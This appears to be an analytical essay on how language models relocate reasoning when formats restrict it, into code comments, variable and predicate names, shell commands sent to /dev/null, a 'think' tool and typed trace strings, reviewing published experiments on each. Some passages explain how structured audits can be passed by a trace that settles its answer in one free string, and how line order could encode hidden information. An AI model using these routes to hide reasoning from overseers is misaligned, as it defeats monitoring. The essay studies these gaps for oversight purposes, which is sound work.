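A model told to use code may still do its reasoning in text. In *Steering Large Language Models between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning*, Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues (2024) gave models four numbers and asked for an expression equal to 24. GPT-3.5 wrote a program that searched through the possible expressions. The newer GPT-4o-mini guessed expressions in prose and comments and used code only to evaluate each guess, including (12 − 6) × 4 + 1, which is 25. On this task, telling models to answer in code worked no better than telling them to answer in text, and sometimes worked worse.

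The interpreter did at least catch GPT-4o-mini's bad guesses. A later example in *CodeSteer* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2025) went less well. GPT-4o wrote in its introductory text that it had tested various combinations and found (3 × 8) − (13 − 5) = 24, although the expression equals 16. It then wrote a program to evaluate the expression and present the result as the answer.

Chen, Hao and colleagues report that code often merely hard-codes an answer, and they built a tool to counter this. A rule-based script scores each program for signs of real computation, such as loops, searches and permutations, and a small guiding model uses the score when deciding whether to ask for another attempt. GPT-4o's average normalised score over 37 tasks was 86.4 with the script and 77.3 without it. These averages measure accuracy, so they don't show how many hard-coded programs remained. A loop that has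 no effect on the answer would also raise the script's score for a program, so a model trained to score well on the script might learn to add one.

When a model does better with code than with direct answers, some of the gain may come from free text, since programs have room for comments and strings. *Representation Robustness Under Executable Reasoning Constraints in Large Language Models* (2026) compares programs, which must compute the solution and assign it to a specified variable, with answers that must not include an explanation. But a program can also fill the variable by assigning a constant, without computing the solution.

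### Reasoning in shell commands

Many models can now run commands on a computer as well as write programs. The programmer Armin Ronacher reports an odd use of that ability. Ronacher (2026), in *What Is Reasoning*, writes that he and others have seen older models, with thinking disabled, reason inside the tool for running shell commands and send the text to `/dev/null`, a destination that discards whatever it receives. Such a command might look like this:

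```
echo "146 people at 40 per bus is 3.65, so round up to 4" > /dev/null
```

The command displays nothing and changes no file. Its only lasting effect is to add the sentence to the model's context, where later tokens can depend on it. A model that can no longer use its usual place for reasoning can therefore reason in commands like this one instead.

This report is a single sentence in a practitioner's blog post. Ronacher doesn't name the models, show a transcript or say how often it happened, and the report doesn't show whether the text improved the models' work. His explanation of the mechanism is reasonable, though. He describes the place where a model reasons as a convention learned in training, which teaches the model to put its scratch work in one section of the output and its answer in another. Some software disables thinking by inserting the marker that closes the reasoning section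 before the model writes anything. This doesn't remove any tendency the model has to work things out in writing.

Disabling thinking has since become harder with some models. According to the documentation of Inspect, an evaluation tool from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), thinking is always on in Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and in its Fable and Mythos 5 models. Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Haiku 5.5 still let users turn it off, but Opus 5 and Haiku 5.5 do so only at effort settings up to "high". A masking test on one of the always-on models therefore can't remove the main place where the model reasons.

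### A tool that does nothing

In March 2025, Anthropic deliberately gave its models a similar outlet. Anthropic's *The "think" tool* (2025) presents a tool for Claude to call in the middle of a complex task. Willison (2025), in *The "think" tool*, reproduces a definition with one required argument, a string called "thought", and writes that the tool "does nothing at all". According to its description, the tool doesn't obtain new information or change any database. It just appends the thought to a log.

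Technically, the "think" tool differs little from the `echo` command. In both, the model writes a string in a tool call that has no outside effect, and any benefit to the model comes from writing it. But the "think" tool labels its strings as reasoning, so an overseer can collect them all from a log. Text inside shell commands is harder to collect because the overseer first has to find it among commands that do real work.

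Anthropic tested the tool with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on τ-bench, which simulates customer-service conversations. The score is the proportion of tasks the model completes in a single attempt. On retail tasks, it rose from 0.783 to 0.812 with the tool alone. On airline tasks, it rose from 0.370 to 0.570, but for those tasks Anthropic had also added a prompt with examples of how to reason about customer requests.

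In a table in the same post, which gives slightly different airline figures, the model scored 0.332 without the tool, 0.404 with the tool alone and 0.584 with the tool and the prompt. So roughly 7 of the 25 percentage points gained came from providing a place to write, and the rest came with instructions on what to write there. The model's built-in thinking mode, without the prompt, scored 0.412, about the same as the tool alone. None of the four configurations used the prompt without the tool, either by itself or with the thinking mode, so the prompt's separate effect is unknown.

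Better thinking modes have since made the tool less useful. In December 2025 Anthropic added a note recommending its thinking mode over the tool in most cases, and Docker's *Think Tool* documentation calls such a tool unnecessary for models that can reason internally. Ronacher suspects that a custom "think" tool draws reasoning out of a model only when the model's own thinking is disabled, which would make the tool's string argument a substitute for the thinking mode.

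### Testing whether reasoning has moved

These cases support the modest claim that a model prevented from reasoning in one place may do so in another. Ronacher's shell commands are the most direct example and the least documented. GPT-4o-mini also fits the pattern, because it was asked to answer with a program and wrote solutions in ordinary prose in the comments. Neither case includes a comparison of the same model on the same problems before and after such a restriction.

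Such a measurement would start by counting free text everywhere the model can write it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model writes 60 tokens of comments and 5 tokens of explanatory strings per program. A grammar then blocks the comments, and the strings grow to 45 tokens. Forty of the 60 tokens have reappeared, so about two-thirds of the text has moved. (Someone has to separate explanatory strings from those the program needs, such as a label in its output.)

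Token counts can't show whether the strings do the same job as the comments did. For that, the experimenter needs accuracy under four conditions:

| Comments | Explanatory strings | Accuracy (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed | Allowed | 80% |
| Blocked | Allowed | 78% |
| Allowed | Blocked | 80% |
| Blocked | Blocked | 69% |

Blocking comments alone costs 2 points, and blocking strings alone costs nothing. An experimenter who ran only those two tests would conclude that the model hardly needs either. Blocking both costs 11 points, because each had been covering for the other. In general, if two outlets are substitutes,

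loss(both blocked) > loss(first blocked) + loss(second blocked).

The model could still put free text in names under all four conditions, and a shell has more places for it. Even if a grammar rejected every `echo` to `/dev/null`, the model could write the same sentence in a file name or a commit message, where free text has a legitimate purpose.

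## Variable and predicate names

A grammar can exclude comments but not names, because programs need names for their variables and logical formulas need a symbol for every property they mention. The words inside a name are still free text, because the checker uses the name only to match repeated references to the same thing.

Here is the bus program with neutral names:

```
1  from math import ceil
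2  v1 = 137
3  v2 = 9
4  v3 = 40
5  v4 = ceil((v1 + v2) / v3)
```

It still computes 4. More generally, let *r* be a consistent renaming, which replaces each name with the same new one everywhere and never gives two things the same name. Then

verdict(*r*(*y*)) = verdict(*y*).

The renaming must not change any name that refers to something outside the program. For example, `ceil` belongs to Python's maths library, and a checker that looks for a field called "answer" has to find one. In logic, too, a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when both are renamed in the same way.

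A model's next step may depend on whether a variable is named `seats_per_bus` or `v3`. A long name can store a whole calculation, but even a short one can connect the variable to what the model learned in training about seats and buses. Most experiments on names use short ones, so they test that connection.

### A condition inside a predicate name

In first-order logic, a predicate is a symbol for a property or a relation. Suppose a text says that Amira is a pupil with a signed consent form. A model could translate this with two predicates,

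Pupil(amira) ∧ SignedConsent(amira),

or with one,

PupilWithSignedConsent(amira).

Now ask a logic solver whether Amira has a signed consent form, which is the formula SignedConsent(amira). From the first translation the answer follows in one step, since "A and B" implies B. From the second it doesn't follow at all. The solver treats PupilWithSignedConsent as a single unit with no parts, and nothing in the premises links it to SignedConsent. With neutral names this is obvious: P1(amira) doesn't imply P2(amira). The model could supply the link as an extra premise,

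∀x (PupilWithSignedConsent(x) → SignedConsent(x)),

but unless it does, the solver answers "uncertain".

That mistake only costs an answer. A merged name can also produce an answer that deserves less trust than it gets. Suppose pupils with a signed consent form may board the bus, and the text says only that Ben is a pupil. With separate predicates, the model writes

∀x (Pupil(x) ∧ SignedConsent(x) → MayBoard(x))
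Pupil(ben)

and the solver can't derive MayBoard(ben), because the form is missing. With a merged predicate, the model might write

∀x (PupilWithSignedConsent(x) → MayBoard(x))
PupilWithSignedConsent(ben)

and the solver proves that Ben may board. The proof is valid, but its second premise is unsupported. A reader who sees the words "signed consent" in a machine-checked proof may assume that the solver checked for the form, when it only matched one symbol with another. (The model could also have written SignedConsent(ben) without any basis. That claim would at least stand on a line of its own, where a reader could compare it with the text.)

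### Merged predicates in LINC

In *LINC* (2023), a language model translates a problem into first-order logic, and the solver Prover9 determines whether the conclusion is true, false or uncertain. In one problem, the model described Heinrich Schmidt with the single predicate NaziGermanPolitician. Prover9 then returned "uncertain" for the conclusion that Schmidt was German, although the text implied it.

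Two other kinds of error come from treating a symbol as a word. One problem included a rule about what happens when a person reads a book and the fact that Harry had read *Walden*. The translation left out that Harry is a person, which an English reader infers from the name, but "Harry" is an arbitrary label to Prover9. Models also used the same name in incompatible roles, as in Summer(July4) and Loves(Alex, Summer), which Prover9 rejects. These clashes were the most common syntax error. Syntax errors of all kinds affected 13% of GPT-4's translations and 38% of those by the smaller StarCoder+.

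The table compares GPT-4 using the solver to GPT-4 using an ordinary chain of thought on 182 problems from FOLIO, a set of expert-written logic problems. Precision is the share of "true" and "false" answers that were correct. Recall is the share of problems with a true or false conclusion that the system answered correctly.

| | With solver | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72.5% | 75.3% |
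| Answered "uncertain" | 57% | 41% |
| Precision | 93% | 81% |
| Recall | 60% | 75% |

The difference in accuracy could be due to chance, but the errors differ in kind. By these figures, the solver gave a wrong "true" or "false" on about 3% of the problems, and the chain of thought on about 11%. GPT-4's translations mostly left information out, as with Amira, and rarely added false information, as with Ben. But FOLIO supplies all the explicit premises, and a model that makes up its own as it reasons has more opportunity to assert a condition that nobody has established. *LINC* gives no count of merged predicates, so missing background facts like Harry's may account for more of the low recall than merged predicates do.

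### Single-letter names in PAL

In *PAL* (2022), Codex answered word problems by writing Python programs, which an interpreter ran. Codex learned the format from worked examples in its prompt. In one example, Olivia has $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each, and the program defines `money_initial`, `bagels` and `bagel_cost`. A second set of examples used the names `a`, `b` and `c` instead. A third kept the letters but added a comment above each line, such as "price of each bagel".

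| Worked examples | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Meaningful names | 71.8% |
| Single letters and comments | 69.0% |
| Chain of thought in prose | 63.1% |
| Single letters | 59.0% |

Replacing descriptive variable names with single letters lowered Codex's accuracy by 12.8 percentage points, and adding comments restored 10 of those points. Performance therefore depended on having descriptive words somewhere in the code, but much less on whether they were in names or comments. A test that masked only comments would have missed most of this effect. With single-letter names and no comments, Codex did worse than when it reasoned in prose, although the interpreter was doing the arithmetic.

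The scores appear to come from GSM8K, which has 1,319 problems. An unpaired comparison of that size has a 95% interval of about ±3.6 points, so the loss is clear, but the 2.8 points still missing with comments may be due to chance. The experiment had no control with filler text in place of the comments, so some of the recovery may be due to the extra tokens. It also changed only the examples, so Codex could still have written meaningful names, and a strict ban on them might have lowered scores further.

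### Mystery Blocksworld

Planning problems allow a cleaner test because an experimenter can rename everything in the problem. In Blocksworld, a hand moves blocks one at a time until they form the required stacks. *PlanBench* (2022), a collection of planning tests, includes Mystery Blocksworld, which has the same rules under other names. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) describes the renaming. Picking up a block becomes "Attack object". This requires that the block has nothing on top of it ("Province object"), that it is on the table ("Planet object"), and that the hand is empty ("Harmony"). Afterwards the hand holds the block ("Pain object").

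A conventional planning program treats the two versions as the same problem. Another version uses random strings in place of misleading words. These are the shares of 600 problems, with at most five blocks each, that two OpenAI models solved:

| Model | Ordinary names | Misleading words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 34.3% | 4.3% | 2.0% |
| o1-preview | 97.8% | 52.8% | 37.3% |

The o1-preview row is from *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024), which also tested ten ordinary language models. The best of these solved 62.6% of the problems with ordinary names, and none reached 5% with misleading words. (Gemini 1.5 Pro refused the renamed problems as harmful, presumably because of words like "attack".) Unlike these models, o1-preview wrote a long chain of thought before answering. It took an average of 40 seconds on a problem with ordinary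 names and 83 seconds on one with misleading words. Its random-string problems also came in a more formal prompt, so the names may not explain all of that last drop. The effect also appears outside blocks problems. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), o1-preview solved 94% of a set of package-delivery problems and 52% of a renamed set.

Even when Valmeekam and colleagues told GPT-4 in the prompt what the new words stood for, it solved only 10% of the problems. Knowing the translation and using it throughout a plan seem to be different skills. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) reports a related failure, in which a model given the renamed actions tended to answer with the original Blocksworld ones.

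The latest models' performance drops much less when names are replaced. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) used 360 new tasks from eight planning domains, with random strings for all names. The tasks are far harder than PlanBench's, with up to 477 blocks, so only the change between columns can be compared with the earlier results.

| Model | Ordinary names | Random strings | Change |
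|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |

If we treat the two conditions as independent, chance could explain Gemini 3.1 Pro's loss of 14 tasks (the 95% interval is about ±25 tasks) but not GPT-5's loss of 53.

Recognising the disguised domains doesn't seem to explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro did well. Its chain of thought often identified four of the eight domains from their structure alone, and never the other four. If recognition had helped, the model should have lost more tasks in the domains it didn't recognise. It lost seven in each group, going from 104 to 97 in the recognised domains and from 141 to 134 in the others.

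The model did write a much longer chain of thought for the renamed tasks, sometimes reaching the limit of 65,536 tokens. This extra reasoning may have partly made up for the loss of the help that names normally give. If so, arbitrary names would hurt performance more in a model that can't reason before answering.

In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) tested an older model, Qwen 2.5-72B, and told it to return only the plan. They replaced a growing share of the names in the same 40 Blocksworld problems with meaningless tokens. The model solved 67.5% of the problems (27) with no names replaced, 47.5% with half replaced and 40.0% (16) with all replaced. The separate 95% intervals for the first and last scores overlap slightly. A paired comparison might show whether the drop was due to chance, but the paper doesn't report one.

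Qwen's 40% is far above the near-zero scores of 2024, but the problems were easier. Debnath and colleagues measured this on a pool of 126 problems. Half of these needed four moves or fewer, including 15 that needed none.

### Misleading names in code

In Blocksworld, "attack" and "harmony" suggest no particular plan. Names in code can do more harm by suggesting the wrong computation. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, asked seven small open models to predict the output of short functions. The two strongest, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and SmolLM3-3B, gave these results:

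| Names in the function | DeepSeek-R1 distilled | SmolLM3-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.8% | 45.0% |
| Meaningless | 64.2% | 44.0% |
| Misleading | 51.8% | 34.2% |

Meaningless names made almost no difference, while misleading ones lowered both models' scores by at least 10 points. Each figure comes from only 20 functions, which Le and colleagues presented with many different prompts, so the results might not apply to other code. They do suggest that a model could make mistakes when reading its own earlier steps if it gave a variable a name that no longer fits the value. Replacing such a name with a meaningless one like `v3` might raise accuracy.

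PAL is the only one of these experiments in which the model chose the names itself. In the others, the experimenters supplied the names, so those experiments measure how much a model relies on the words it reads. None of them shows how often models put extra reasoning into names they choose.

### Training on code with altered names

Names might also affect what a model learns from code, whether or not it needs them while answering. In *Which Programming Language and What Features at Pre-training Stage*, Uchiyama, Kojima and colleagues (2024) trained small models from scratch on different versions of a set of Python code, then tested them on English logic problems with three possible answer labels. The model trained on unaltered code got 34% right, and the one trained on code without comments got 23%. Models scored 0% when trained on either of two other versions without comments, one with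 random strings as identifiers and one with the original identifiers shuffled among positions.

It is easy to read too much into those zeros. Guessing among three labels would give about 33%, so even the best model was at chance, and a model that scored 0% wasn't giving usable labels at all. With random identifiers and no comments, the training data contained hardly any English, but the test was in English. Shuffling keeps the English words but renames variables inconsistently, which breaks the links between a variable's definition and its uses, so the shuffled programs no longer make sense.

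*On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (Waheed, Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead fine-tuned models already trained on English, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on altered code. One version replaced every name the programmer had chosen with a placeholder such as `var_4`. Others removed the comments, moved them to the wrong places or replaced them with nonsense. Over 3,331 experiments, damaging the code's structure reduced performance more than damaging its meaning, particularly on maths and coding tasks. Models trained on corrupted code with misleading signals remained competitive if the code kept its surface patterns. The coding scores are less certain because another language model graded the answers without running them.

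A developer could therefore probably fine-tune an existing model on code with neutral names without badly damaging its general reasoning. Neither study measured how well the model would then solve problems while writing neutral names itself. Codex had not been specifically trained to use single-letter names, so training might reduce the drop in performance that PAL found.

### Automatic renaming as a remedy

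An overseer could rename everything in a finished program or proof. This costs no accuracy and removes words that might mislead a reader. Ben's proof would become

∀x (P1(x) → P2(x))
P1(ben)
therefore P2(ben),

and nobody would take that as evidence of a signed form. But the model still had the original words while it was writing.

To prevent that, the names have to be neutral from the start. Constrained decoding could require each new name to be the next in the series `v1`, `v2`, `v3`. The model could then no longer store a calculation in a name, but it would also lose the help that descriptive names give. In PAL, that help raised Codex's score by 12.8 points. A model like Gemini 3.1 Pro might lose little, but its results came with a long chain of thought in prose. An overseer who wants all the reasoning in a checkable format would have to turn that off, and nobody has measured how much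 neutral names hurt a current model's performance without it.

Neutral names also make the result harder to read. Le and colleagues compared their models with 50 computer science students who had predicted outputs in an earlier study. The students' overall accuracy barely changed, from 40.5% with the original names to 38.7% with meaningless ones. Beginners' accuracy fell from 34.2% to 26.7%, while the most experienced group's rose from 40.5% to 44.0%, though both groups were small.

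*When Names Disappear* (2025) reports that removing names and prose from code made language models much worse at describing its purpose, while their predictions of its behaviour mostly held up. Predicting an output only requires following the steps, but an overseer usually wants to know what the code is for. A model that monitors another model's code might therefore miss a harmful purpose if the names were changed, even if it could still trace every step.

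The obvious compromise is a glossary that links each neutral name to the original. A logical translation needs one anyway, because nobody can judge whether P1(ben) is true without knowing what P1 means. The glossary is free text, but it is short and all in one place, so an overseer could read all of it and question any entry that combines several conditions, such as "pupil with a signed consent form".

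Without a glossary, another model would have to guess the names, and its guesses may be wrong. *More Context, Mixed Results* (2026) tested three language models on 175,864 methods from deliberately obscured programs, and its findings give less reason to expect that names can be restored from start to finish. In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026), a case study of Claude Opus 4.6, wrong but plausible names survived in the code the model reconstructed. Guessed names could therefore mislead a reader, as the original names might have.

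Renaming also leaves the model some choices that the checker ignores. If any neutral name is allowed, the model can write `v7` instead of `v2`, but numbering names by first appearance removes that choice. The order of the lines is harder to fix. Lines 2 to 4 of the renamed bus program can go in any of 3! = 6 orders without changing the answer. Ten independent definitions have 10! orders, about 3.6 million, which in principle is enough to encode any six-digit number. The model can also write `v2 + v1` for `v1 + v2`, or define a variable and never use it.

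Most variation in line order and unused variables is probably harmless. A tool can sort the independent lines of a finished program and delete the unused variables. Imposing a fixed order while the model is writing is riskier, because the order it chooses may reflect how it is working through the problem.

Renaming also can't change how a model groups conditions into predicates. P1 still stands for two conditions, so the solver still can't detect that one of them was never established for Ben.

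## String arguments and notes fields in typed records

Renaming does not restrict what the model uses each name for. A typed record restricts this somewhat, because its designer fixes the step names in advance and specifies the type of value each slot accepts. The model can then use its own words only in the slots that accept text, but if one of those slots is large enough, it can hold all the reasoning.

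### Reasoning steps written as function calls

Leng, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-structured LLM Reasoners Can Be Rigorously Audited*, trained a small model to reason in records of this kind. Each step has a function name, inputs and outputs. On the bus problem, part of such a record, called a trace, might look like this:

```
1  Calling convert_to_equations(("137 pupils", "9 teachers", "40 seats per bus"))...
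2  ...convert_to_equations returned ("people = 137 + 9", "buses = people / 40, rounded up")
3  Calling simplify_equation("buses = people / 40, rounded up", ("people = 137 + 9",))...
4  ...simplify_equation returned "buses = 4"
```

The model wrote both the calls and the results here, much as the KG2Code model predicted results in its comments. No program ran, although the text looks like the log of a Python program. The model does the addition, division and rounding internally, between lines 3 and 4. The function names come from a restricted vocabulary for each task, but a step can take and return any text.

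Cohen and Cohen (2024) introduced the format in *Watch Your Steps*, where they got models to use it by putting worked examples in the prompt. Leng and colleagues instead trained Qwen2.5-7B to use it by default. They fine-tuned the model on traces that Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 3.7 wrote for a mixture of reasoning, maths and medical problems, then used reinforcement learning on maths and medical problems. The model earned one reward for a correct answer and another for a well-formed trace, which a program checked by matching text patterns. Neither reward depended on whether the strings inside the trace made sense.

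For comparison, they gave the same base model the same two stages of training with ordinary chains of thought.

| Test | Ordinary chain of thought | Semi-structured trace |
|---|---|---|
| Medical formulas | 75.9% | 83.6% |
| Medical rules | 38.4% | 43.2% |
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 90.5% | 90.9% |
| MATH500 (harder maths) | 77.0% | 75.2% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 38.4% | 34.3% |
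| Average of all ten tests | 59.1% | 59.9% |

The format therefore didn't lower scores on average, and the gains were mostly on the medical tests. In these, the prompt contains a patient's notes and either a formula or a list of rules for adding up points, which the model uses to work out a clinical score. Judging by the reported percentages, the rules test has 380 problems, which gives the 4.8-point gain an interval of about ±7 points, so it could be chance. The gain on formulas is clearer, but it may not be due to the format alone, because Claude wrote the medical traces while the ordinary chains of thought came from the benchmark's own solutions.

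The answer key may also contain mistakes. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn’t Measure What You Think* (2026) found more than 20 errors in the calculators behind the original benchmark. Leng and colleagues cleaned the data but describe correcting the answers for only one calculator, so they may have marked some correct answers as wrong.

### Audits of the steps

Leng and colleagues designed the format mainly to make reasoning easier to analyse, and they wrote short programs, called audits, to test the finished traces. One audit counts the steps that evaluate a rule and compares the total with the number of rules the model extracted at the start. If the numbers differ, the model probably skipped a rule. These are some of the results:

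| Audit | Traces that failed | Accuracy of failing traces | Accuracy of passing traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules: one data-extraction step per rule | 13.2% | 22% | 46% |
| Rules: one evaluation step per rule | 14.0% | 21% | 47% |
| Rules: all results summed correctly | 20.3% | 26% | 48% |
| Formulas: result formatted well | 22.0% | 77% | 86% |
| Formulas: arithmetic correct | 49.0% | 84% | 83% |

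On the rules test, a failed audit meant the answer was more likely to be wrong. The arithmetic audit did not help predict wrong answers, probably because it required exact equality while the benchmark accepted answers within a tolerance. A model that rounds would fail the audit and still get the problem right.

Passing an audit is much weaker evidence. The model got 216 of the 380 rules problems wrong. The summing audit flagged 77 traces, about 57 of which had wrong answers, so it missed roughly three-quarters of the wrong answers. A failed audit also doesn't prove that the flagged step caused the error, because a problem with many rules gives the model more chances both to skip one and to make some other mistake.

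Leng and colleagues also built audits that nobody has to write by hand. These typicality audits reduce a trace to the sequence of its step names, *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ, and estimate how common that sequence is. The simplest version to take account of order multiplies the probability of each name given the one before:

P(*s*₁, …, *s*ₙ) = P(*s*₁) × P(*s*₂ | *s*₁) × … × P(*s*ₙ | *s*ₙ₋₁).

The researchers fitted several such models to the traces without using data on which answers were correct, then compared the most typical third of the traces with the least typical third. With a model that looks at three names at a time, the most typical third was right 95% of the time on formulas and the least typical third 72%. A model that only counts how often each name appears, ignoring order, gave the same two figures. The useful signal may therefore be how many steps of each kind a trace has. It may even be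 mostly the trace's length, since multiplying more probabilities gives a smaller product unless the score corrects for length.

Typical reasoning can also be wrong. When Claude Sonnet 3.5 used worked examples to write traces for the rules problems, 32% of the most typical third of its traces were right, compared with 46% of the least typical third, though this difference could be due to chance.

### A trace that passes with its reasoning in one string

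Most of these audits don't read what the strings say, and those that do read only numbers or formatting.

| Audit | What it examines | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| One step per rule | Step names and the number of rules | What the rules and the data say |
| Output has the right type | Whether a value is a list, string or number | Whether the value is right |
| Formula result formatted well | The form of one string | Whether its numbers fit the patient |
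| Arithmetic correct | The value of an expression | Where its numbers came from |
| Results summed correctly | The points and their total | Why each rule earned its points |
| Typicality | The sequence of step names | Every input and output |

It is easy to construct a trace that gets past them. Suppose a school scores the risk of a trip with three rules, each worth one point: more than 100 pupils, a pupil who needs medication, and a journey of more than two hours. The notes for a museum trip mention 137 pupils and a three-hour journey and say that nobody needs medication, so the score should be 2. A model writes this trace (shortened, with an arrow before each output):

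```
1  analyze_input(problem) -> (["over 100 pupils", "medication", "over 2 hours"], notes, "score?")
2  get_data("over 100 pupils", notes) -> "137. Museum trips usually score 3, so give every rule its point."
3  eval_rule("over 100 pupils", "137") -> 1
4  get_data("medication", notes) -> "none needed"
5  eval_rule("medication", "none needed") -> 1
6  get_data("over 2 hours", notes) -> "3 hours"
7  eval_rule("over 2 hours", "3 hours") -> 1
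8  sum_rules([1, 1, 1]) -> 3
```

The trace has one extraction step and one evaluation step for each rule, its values have the right types, and its sum is correct. Its step names are in the same order as those of a sound trace, so every typicality model assigns both traces the same probability. But the model that wrote the trace decided the answer in the string on line 2, and the remaining steps only complete the required format.

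If one pupil had needed medication, the same shortcut would have given the right answer, and training would have rewarded it. Leng and colleagues make the same point about flawed traces that reach a correct answer.

Leng and colleagues also found a model whose traces had good structure but bad content, because of error rather than concealment. Given worked examples of the format, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed each of the reported structural audits on fewer than 5% of the rules problems. Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed most of the audits reported for it on about 15%. Yet Qwen solved only 31.1% of the problems, compared with 38.7% for Claude. The researchers explain that Qwen laid out the steps correctly but made mistakes in carrying them out.

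An audit could catch the error on line 5 by using ordinary code to make the comparison. The extraction steps would have to return typed values, such as 137, false and 3, so that the code could apply the rules to them. Medication would then earn no point, regardless of the text on line 2. The scoring would no longer depend on the strings, but the model would still have to read the notes, and an overseer would still have to check that it read them correctly.

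If a step can't be turned into code, an overseer could still test whether it uses only its stated inputs. Cohen and Cohen describe methods for verifying what they call the "modularity" of steps. In a fully modular trace, the output on line 5 would depend only on the rule and the words "none needed". A simple test is to give the model only those two inputs and ask for the output several times. If it usually returned 0, the original 1 probably came from elsewhere in the trace.

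None of these experiments restricted the extra room in the trained model's strings, so it is unknown how much the model relies on it. The strings can't be fully masked to test this, because they also carry the data. An experimenter could instead limit each string to a number or a short excerpt from the notes and measure how far accuracy falls.

### Turning prose into a record afterwards

Another option is to let a model reason in prose and convert the result into a record later. *TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) proposes a record that an AI system would have to write before saving a memory or approving a plan. The main record has 33 fields, and claims about causes have ten more.

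One of their examples starts from the argument that pupils who take music lessons score higher in maths, so schools should fund music to raise maths scores. The record splits this into an observed association, a causal claim and a policy recommendation. It provisionally accepts the association, defers judgement on the causal claim and rejects the recommendation as stated. An abridged record of the causal claim might read:

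| Field | Entry | Kind of entry |
|---|---|---|
| `claim_text` | Funding music lessons would raise maths scores | Prose |
| `reasoning_family` | Causal | Chosen from a list |
| `causal_rung` | Intervention | Chosen from a list |
| `warrants` | Music training causes the higher scores | Prose |
| `role_states` (for the warrant) | Reconstructed | Chosen from a list |
| `missing_evidence` | Random assignment to music lessons | Prose |
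| `final_status` | Defer | Chosen from a list |

The list entries allow a program to act on the record, for example by blocking any plan that rests on a deferred claim. But the claim, the assumption behind it and the missing evidence are still in ordinary language. Someone also has to label the claim as being about an intervention, and if they label it an association instead, it will face an easier test.

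In the procedure Chang and Chang describe, a language model does most of this translation. The specification accepts a valid record from any source, including the system whose reasoning the record describes. Chang and Chang recognise that this looks circular, but reply that other parts of the system can check a model's output once it is in typed fields. This works for some fields. For example, a program can use a causal graph to determine whether the available data could establish an effect, but a model or a person still has to supply the graph.

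They also acknowledge that automatic checks "verify field consistency, not field truth". In an invented flood rescue, a forecast gives a boat a 0.92 chance of success on one route. The check holds the boat back because the record also scores how far conditions differ from those the forecasting model covers, and that score, 0.82, is over the limit. If the writer of the record had entered a low score, the check could have let the boat go.

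The record is written after the reasoning, so its prose can't have helped the model reach its conclusion, and removing the prose wouldn't reduce accuracy on the question. Being written afterward also makes the record uncertain evidence of how the model got there. The writer added the assumption that music training causes higher scores, which isn't in the original sentence, to make the argument complete. A record of a chain of thought could likewise contain a sensible assumption that the model never made. TRACE labels such additions "reconstructed", but it relies on the writer to assign the label.

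Free text in string arguments and notes fields could affect later decisions, since Chang and Chang want the parts of a system to exchange reasoning only through typed records. Their proposal is a specification with no test results yet. They say their eight-stage procedure isn't justified if a single model call produces equally good records at a similar cost.

### Short notes with length limits

A designer can also allow notes but limit their length. Dottxt, a vendor of structured-output tools, recommends this in its documentation for text classification tasks. The model produces a label, then one to three pieces of evidence of 10 to 140 characters each, then a decision summary of 20 to 240 characters, and then a confidence level.

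A reviewer can read such a note in seconds, and a program can enforce the length limits. These limits rule out a long chain of thought, but they allow up to 660 characters, or about 110 words, which is enough for a short one. The working for the bus problem, "146 people at 40 per bus is 3.65, so round up to 4", takes 50 characters.

According to dottxt, the pattern keeps the accuracy benefits of reasoning. That is doubtful because the fixed order makes the model choose the label before it writes the evidence or summary. Unless the model reasoned earlier, for instance in a thinking mode, these notes can only explain a decision it has already made. Putting them before the label would let them influence the choice, though whether that makes JSON answers more accurate is a separate question.

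A length limit can't force the model to base its reasoning on the input, although the documentation also claims this. A made-up observation can fit in 140 characters too. A program could check each piece of evidence against the input and reject any that doesn't appear there word for word. The model could also give just the start and end positions of each excerpt, which would remove the free text. An input of 1,000 characters has about 500,000 possible excerpts, so choosing one conveys at most 19 bits, compared with about 920 bits for a free string of 140 keyboard characters.

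This would show the reviewer real excerpts, but the model could still pick ones that had nothing to do with its decision. It would also suit only tasks where the evidence is in the input, and the sentence about rounding up to 4 buses isn't an excerpt from the input.

### Structured comments in an instruction file

Specifying what a note must contain may matter more than limiting its length. The best evidence comes from the instruction files that coding agents read before they start work, such as CLAUDE.md. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, tracked these files in 1,867 public code repositories and found that the number of instructions more than tripled over a file's lifetime. Chakrabarti attributes this growth to instructions being easy to add but risky to delete once nobody remembers why they are there.

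To test this, Chakrabarti gave two models a task with two or three hidden requirements, such as a ban on commas. In each round, one model, the executor, followed the current instructions to do the task, and a program checked its answer against a sample of the requirements. The other model, the maintainer, received only a vague complaint about each failure and could add or delete instructions. Every round started with a fresh maintainer, whose only information about earlier rounds came from the file. Both roles used Claude Haiku 4.5.

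In one condition, the maintainer attaches a comment to each instruction. Later maintainers read the comments, but the software strips them before the executor sees the file. A comment is a single line of up to 1,024 characters and has set parts:

- a hypothesis about the hidden requirement, with evidence
- the failure that prompted the instruction
- an observation that would refute the hypothesis
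- hypotheses that earlier rounds ruled out
- any deleted instruction that the new one replaces.

Another condition replaced this form with a free-form narrative, and a third had no comments. The table shows how many more instructions the files contained after 15 rounds than the benchmark's reference sets, with 95% intervals.

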